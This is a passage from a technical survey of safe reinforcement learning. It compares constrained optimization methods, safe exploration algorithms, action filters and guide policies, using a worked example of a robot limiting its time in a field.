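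Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) adds a logarithmic barrier, $\frac1t\ln(-R)$, which falls to minus infinity as the policy approaches the limit from inside. With $t=100$, the robot would settle at a field share of 0.293, while the quadratic penalty with $\beta=100$ leaves it at 0.306. With the barrier, the policy settles inside the limit, but the agent must start there, and the logarithm is undefined once an estimated cost exceeds the limit.

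An augmented Lagrangian adds a multiplier to a quadratic penalty, which keeps discouraging overshoot even as the penalty's own slope shrinks toward zero. Suppose the robot uses $\beta=10$, finds the best policy in each round, and then adds the penalty's slope, $2\beta R$, to the multiplier. The overshoot falls from 0.034 to 0.016, 0.007 and 0.003 over the first four rounds. By the fourth round it is smaller than with a fixed penalty of $\beta=100$.

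CSPO, by Belouadah and colleagues, also combines the two. It weakens the quadratic correction where small policy changes have a large effect on cost, to avoid overshooting. They tested it against 11 other methods on nine simulated movement and navigation tasks, with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table shows the number of tasks in which each method's average cost near the end of training was within the limit.

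| Method | Treatment of the limit | Tasks within it |
|---|---|---|
| CSPO | Multiplier and scaled quadratic penalty | 9 |
| EPO | Penalty that grows during training | 8 |
| PPO-Lag | Adjusted multiplier | 5 |
| CPPO-PID | Multiplier with PID control | 5 |
| IPO | Logarithmic barrier | 1 |

EPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 in only one task, where its average cost was 25.2. IPO reached almost 35 in one task, despite a barrier meant to keep it inside the limit, and CPO exceeded the limit in three of the four navigation tasks. EPO's results were partly due to its being conservative, as its cost was only 11 to 19 in the five movement tasks. PPO-Lag earned more reward than EPO in three of the five tasks where both met the limit.

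CSPO's result may overstate how well it works, since Belouadah and colleagues chose a different correction strength for each of the two kinds of task. All nine tasks also have ordinary rewards, so the results may not carry over to occupancy entropy, where the pseudo-reward changes with the policy.

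## Is the agent safe while it is still learning?

A guarantee about the final policy allows any number of violations during training. The tests of PGP, for example, counted violations only among its late policies, so its early policies could have entered the holes constantly without affecting the result. Such violations don't matter if the agent trains in an accurate simulator, but an agent that learns on real equipment needs safe exploration in the strict sense. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) defines this as requiring all intermediate policies to be safe, as well as the final one.

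### What the agent has to know in advance

Suppose the base-field robot may spend at most 0.3 of its time in the field, and each attempt to return succeeds with an unknown probability $p$. If the robot leaves the base with probability $q$, it spends a fraction $q/(q+p)$ of its time in the field, so it must keep $q$ at or below $3p/7$. If $p$ could be zero, the first trip might never end, so the robot is certain to be safe only if it always waits at the base. But then it never tries to return, so it learns nothing about $p$.

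Prior knowledge breaks this deadlock. In the table, the true value of $p$ is 0.9 and the robot always chooses the largest $q$ it can be sure is safe.

| Known lower bound on $p$ | Largest safe $q$ | Actual field share | Occupancy entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.214 | 0.192 | 1.043 |
| 0.8 | 0.343 | 0.276 | 1.246 |
| 0.9 | 0.386 | 0.300 | 1.286 |

A robot that starts with a bound of 0.5 can visit the field and collect data. If 90% of its attempts to return succeed, it needs about 150 attempts to raise the bound to 0.8 with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error. At $q=0.214$ this takes about 780 steps. The robot can then explore more and collect data faster.

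### Limiting the total violation

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, use "safe exploration" in a weaker sense. They point out that an agent without prior information can't make every policy safe, because it observes the safety signal only after it has acted. Their algorithm, OPDOP, therefore allows violations and limits their total over $K$ episodes,

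$$\Big[\sum_{k=1}^K (b-V_k)\Big]_+,$$

where $V_k$ is the expected total of a safety score in episode $k$ and $b$ is the required minimum. OPDOP adjusts a Lagrange multiplier after each episode and adds a bonus for uncertainty to its value estimates. With episodes of $H$ steps and $d$ features that describe the transitions, both the total violation and the total reward lost are at most of order $dH^{2.5}\sqrt{HK}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

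The average violation per episode is then of order $dH^3/\sqrt K$. With 10 features and 10-step episodes, this is $10^4/\sqrt K$, ignoring constants. No episode can miss the minimum by more than 10, so the bound is uninformative for roughly the first million episodes. The total violation it allows also keeps growing, by a factor of ten for every 100-fold increase in episodes. As in PDPG's guarantee, cautious episodes can cancel dangerous ones.

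Such bounds work for costs that accumulate, such as fuel, but offer little protection when a single violation could destroy the robot. OPDOP also maximizes an ordinary reward, so it isn't designed for even coverage.

### Falling back on a safe policy

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, starts with a conservative policy that already meets the limit, which designers can train in a simulator or from recorded data. It also learns a model of the environment with an estimate of the model's uncertainty. Before the agent takes a proposed action $a_t$, SOOPER computes

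$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t).$$

The first term is the discounted cost of the run so far. $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the safe policy. The estimate is pessimistic because SOOPER adds a penalty to each step's cost in proportion to the model's uncertainty. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the safe policy's action.

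Suppose each step the robot spends in the field costs 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the discounted budget is 3. The safe policy returns to the base and waits there. If $p$ is at least 0.5, a trip has an expected cost of at most $0.9/(1-0.45)\approx1.64$, measured from the moment of departure. After three trips of one step each, the robot has used $0.9+0.729+0.590\approx2.22$ of its budget. A fourth trip at step 6 could add $0.9^6\times1.64\approx0.87$, bringing the total to about 3.09, which is over the budget, so the robot waits. If it already knew that $p$ was at least 0.9, the fourth trip would add at most 0.53 and SOOPER would allow it.

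Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost of every episode stays within the budget. The proof assumes that the safe policy is safe, that the dynamics are smooth with known constants, and that the uncertainty estimates are correct. To improve on the safe policy, the agent practises inside its learned model. A simulated run ends when the safe policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would earn from there. This encourages the agent to find better routes that don't trigger the safe policy. A bonus for visiting uncertain places helps it gather the data it needs to expand the set of safe behaviours.

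In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the safe policy under one set of dynamics, then had the agent continue learning under another. In all five, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training and earned at least as much reward as any other method that met the limit. They also trained a remote-controlled race car, which makes 60 control decisions per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, SOOPER earned about twice the original policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. The simulated costs were averages over batches of 128 runs, so the simulations test only the limit on expected cost.

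SOOPER maximizes reward plus the uncertainty bonus. The bonus shrinks as the model improves, so the final policy is not rewarded for spreading its visits evenly. The safety theorem holds whatever actions the agent proposes, so a designer could combine the fallback rule with the pseudo-reward for occupancy entropy and keep the safety guarantee. The performance guarantee would no longer apply, because it assumes a fixed reward.

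### Exploring first and earning reward later

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) comes closer to exploration without a reward. Its agent starts with a set of policies known to be safe. In the first stage, it repeatedly runs the policy from this set that it expects to visit the states where its model is most uncertain. The new data reduces the worst-case cost estimates, so the agent can add more policies to the set. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximizing reward.

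The theory adds a new policy if it is close enough to a safe one. The worst-case cost of the safe policy, plus a charge for the difference between the two, must not exceed the limit. If the new policy changes every action by a small amount $\delta$, the main part of this charge is

$$\frac{T^2\,C_{\max}\,L_f\,\delta}{\sigma},$$

where $T$ is the length of a run, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step, $L_f$ a bound on how strongly actions affect the next state, and $\sigma$ the noise level. For $T=100$, $C_{\max}=L_f=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, changing each action by 0.00001 already uses up one unit of cost. The set in the proof can therefore grow only in tiny steps.

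Under these assumptions, As and colleagues prove that the agent stays within its expected-cost limit during learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. A practical version with a neural-network model also learned difficult tasks from camera images. It had significantly fewer violations than the methods they compared it with, which is a weaker result than staying within the limit throughout learning.

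The first stage encourages broad coverage, but only while there is something left to learn. Suppose one corridor always behaves the same way and another is unpredictable at first. The agent will prefer the second until it has learned how it works, even if this makes its visits very uneven. Wendl and colleagues also object that reward can be arbitrarily poor during this stage, which is why SOOPER combines exploration and reward from the beginning.

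### Filtering actions with a known rule

Designers sometimes know which actions are dangerous before training starts. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, assume a rule that marks each action in each state as permitted or forbidden. The learner proposes any action it likes, and a filter replaces a forbidden proposal with the nearest permitted action before anything happens. When the learner estimates the value of a state, it also considers only permitted actions:

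$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\max_{a'\text{ permitted in }s'}Q(s',a').$$

Each application of this Bellman equation shrinks errors by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so repeated application converges. Dynamic programming works here because the rule applies separately in each state, with no budget shared between states.

The filter can block every forbidden action from the first step, but this keeps the agent safe only if the rule also forbids actions that make later harm unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a wall may break no rule until it is too close to stop, and then no permitted action can save it. Filters can also distort exploration. Suppose a learner proposes steering angles evenly between −90 and 90 degrees, and the rule permits only −10 to 10. If the filter moves each forbidden angle to the nearest permitted one, about 89% of the proposals become exactly −10 or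 10 degrees. As and colleagues warn that filters can make exploration arbitrarily bad for this kind of reason.

Cai and colleagues tested their method on 26 Atari video games, with 100,000 steps of practice in each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and human play scores 1, its mean score was 3.02, compared with 2.69 for the best alternative. The medians were almost equal, at 1.25 and 1.23. Removing the filter lowered the score in all six games they checked, and in Breakout it fell from 562 to 434. But losing a life is also bad for the score in many of these games, so the results don't show that a filter would improve performance when safety and reward conflict.

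In a separate safety test, the method's median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative. This is a large improvement, but a filter with a complete rule would have prevented all violations.

The filtered agent also visited more distinct states, and visited them more evenly, than agents with other safety methods. However, its objective was reward plus action entropy, not occupancy entropy. (The published value update subtracts action entropy where the objective adds it, which appears to be a sign error.) In a small problem, it would be straightforward to combine a filter with occupancy entropy by deleting the forbidden state-action pairs from the table and keeping the flow equations for the rest. Any forbidden pair left in the table would keep an infinite pseudo-reward, because the filter would never allow it.

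### Learning only where a safe policy goes

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) collects all training data with a policy assumed to stay within a safe set of states. This policy doesn't have to perform well, but it must be random enough to try different actions. Designers can build it from an existing controller or fit it to recordings that contain no unsafe states.

Safe data creates a problem of its own. The agent never sees a bad outcome, so it can't learn from experience which unfamiliar actions to avoid. Lim and colleagues therefore penalize the KL divergence from the data-collecting policy $\pi_b$. With a finite set of actions, the best policy then has the form

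$$\pi(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_b(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. An action that $\pi_b$ never takes keeps a probability of zero. If every sequence of actions open to $\pi_b$ is safe, the new policy is therefore safe too.

This argument fails if $\pi_b$ is safe only because it rarely takes a dangerous action. Suppose $\pi_b$ takes that action once in 1,000 times, and the agent overestimates the action's value by $7\alpha$. The new policy would then take it about half the time, since $e^7\approx1{,}100$. A policy fitted to recordings usually gives every action some probability, even if the recordings contain no unsafe states. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that such a policy isn't strictly safe to run, so they use it only to constrain learning from the recordings. They also accept a small probability of unsafe visits in practice.

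In experiments, the method was safer than the baselines and earned comparable or better rewards. It maximizes reward and can only cover places that $\pi_b$ reaches. Unlike SOOPER and ActSafe, it has no way to enlarge the safe set.

### Enlarging the safe region

Safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), the method of Yang and colleagues, concentrates on enlarging the safe set. It starts with a model that lists several possible next states for each state-action pair, and the true next state must be on the list. A feasible zone is a set of pairs from which the agent can stay safe forever, whichever of the listed states comes next. SEE alternates between two steps:

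1. It finds the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. It collects data throughout that zone and uses the data to remove impossible next states from the model.

The first step uses a Bellman equation for danger. Let $c(s)$ be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. Then

$$G(s,a)=c(s)+\big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\max_{s'}\min_{a'}G(s',a'),$$

where the maximum covers all the next states on the list. If the worst case leads to an unsafe state after $n$ steps, $G$ equals $\gamma^n$, and if the agent can stay safe forever it equals zero. With $\gamma=0.9$, a pair that may be three steps from disaster has a value of 0.729. As with Guardian's rule, a ban on unsafe states has no budget to share, so the agent can solve for safety one state at a time.

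In the second step, the data must also provide information about places outside the zone. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone can't grow without this information. They assume that the environment is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the distance between two next states is at most $L$ times the distance between the state-action pairs that led to them. If the agent knows what happens at the edge of the zone, it can then rule out some next states for state-action pairs just beyond it. Removing every impossible next state is NP-hard, so SEE uses a faster test that may leave some in the model. The resulting zone is still safe but may be smaller.

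In experiments on three control tasks with discrete states and no random noise, SEE broke no limits. The last column shows how much SEE found of the largest zone possible under the true dynamics.

| Task | Rounds | Share of zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mass along a line | 8 | 100% |
| Controlling a pendulum | 14 | 52.05% |
| Steering a unicycle past an obstacle | 10 | 95.78% |

The results depend heavily on prior knowledge. In the first task, where the true value of $L$ is 1.73, SEE found the whole zone with an estimate of 1.90 but only 1.08% of it with an estimate of 2.00. An estimate below the true value would be worse, since SEE could then rule out the true next state and treat a dangerous action as safe. In the first two tasks, the agent also knew the exact dynamics near the resting point. Without this knowledge, SEE stopped after one round in the first task and found 0.04%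 of the zone.

Computation time is another obstacle. The first task has 6,355 state-action pairs, and the running time of the second step can grow with the cube of this number, which is about $2.6\times10^{11}$, before counting the possible next states.

SEE covers the whole feasible zone but doesn't produce a policy that visits it evenly. It also assumes that each run can begin in any chosen state, which removes much of the difficulty of reaching distant states. A designer could use SEE to find a safe zone and then maximize occupancy entropy inside it, if the problem is small enough for both calculations.

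### Training a guide before the real task

An agent can also make its early mistakes in a simulator or laboratory. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) first trains a policy called the guide, which receives safety costs but no reward. A second policy, the student, then learns to earn reward on the real task with the guide's help. The same guide can help many students with different tasks.

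The student receives extra reward for actions the guide is likely to take. The weight on this reward is the Lagrange multiplier for safety, so the student imitates the guide more closely while its own behavior is unsafe and becomes more independent later. The guide can also take control from the student, which begins each run. After the first unsafe interaction, the guide acts until the run ends.

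This rescue rule can keep a run within a budget, but it can't prevent the first violation. If an unsafe interaction costs 1 and the guide's expected future cost is at most $d$ wherever it takes over, the run's expected cost is at most $1+d$. A designer who wants a total of at most $d$ therefore needs a guide whose expected future cost is below $d$. If the agent must never touch a hazard, the guide would have to take over before the first violation, as the safe policy does in SOOPER.

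Yang and colleagues tested the method in three simulated navigation settings with up to eight hazards, using ten random seeds for each setting. Only their method and one competitor stayed safe throughout training, and the competitor used an expert that already knew the target task. Starting the student as a copy of a pretrained policy didn't keep it safe and sometimes made learning harder. Training was safe when only the guide collected data, but the student didn't learn a safe and optimal policy. The student broke the safety limit early in training when it collected all the data itself.

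The guide in these tests maximized action entropy and received a reward for the distance it moved at each step. It covered more ground than a guide without the distance reward, and students learned faster from it. But distance is an imperfect measure of coverage, because a robot that drives back and forth at full speed gets as much reward as one that crosses the whole room. Yang and colleagues left it to future work to study guides that maximize the entropy of visits.

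### CEM as the guide

Yang and Spaan tested that idea on PointGoal and CarButton, using the same guide-and-student method with CEM's policy as the guide. CEM's students learned quickly and safely. MEPOL's students were hardly safer than agents without a guide, and students of the overcautious SAC-λ earned less reward than agents without a guide.

Yang and Spaan counted costs while the students were learning and measured reward in 100 separate test episodes after each epoch. They ran each combination ten times. The SAC-λ result shows that a guide can be perfectly safe and still hinder a student's learning. A student that copies a guide that stays in one corner of the room collects little data about the rest of the room, including the goal.

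Only the students guided by MEPOL had no rescue policy. Testing the CEM-guided students without one would have shown how much of their safety came from imitation alone. The experiment also doesn't account for the guides' own training. CEM doesn't guarantee that its early policies are safe, so it should be trained in a simulator or laboratory unless safety violations during training are acceptable.

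### When the simulator is wrong

Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the simulator is also safe on the real task if the available actions are the same, the real limit is at least as loose as the simulated one, and the simulator preserves the expected future cost of every action. The real task may have extra details that don't affect safety, such as the position of a goal, but the guarantee no longer applies if the costs or dynamics differ in ways that do.

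Suppose the base-field robot's attempts to return from the field always succeed in the simulator but succeed only half the time in reality. A guide trained in the simulator to spend at most a fraction 0.3 of its time in the field leaves base with probability 3/7. In reality, it would spend about 46% of its time in the field. Using it as a rescue policy would repeat the error. The student's violations would also raise the multiplier, which would make the student imitate the faulty guide more closely but also strengthen the penalty for real costs. These two effects would oppose each other.

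Wendl and colleagues address this by assuming a known limit on how much the simulator differs from reality. The safe policy must meet its budget under every set of dynamics within that limit. If the robot's designers know the real return probability is at least 0.8, they can choose $q=0.343$, which is safe for every value from 0.8 to 1. But if the true value is 0.5, this policy still spends about 41% of its time in the field.

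Real data can reveal that the assumed limit is wrong. If the return probability were at least 0.8, the robot would succeed in five or fewer of its first ten attempts at most about 3% of the time. After such a result, the designers should stop the robot and revise the model. This check works for harm that builds up slowly, such as too much time in the field, but it would come too late for a rover whose simulator puts a cliff edge a metre too far away.
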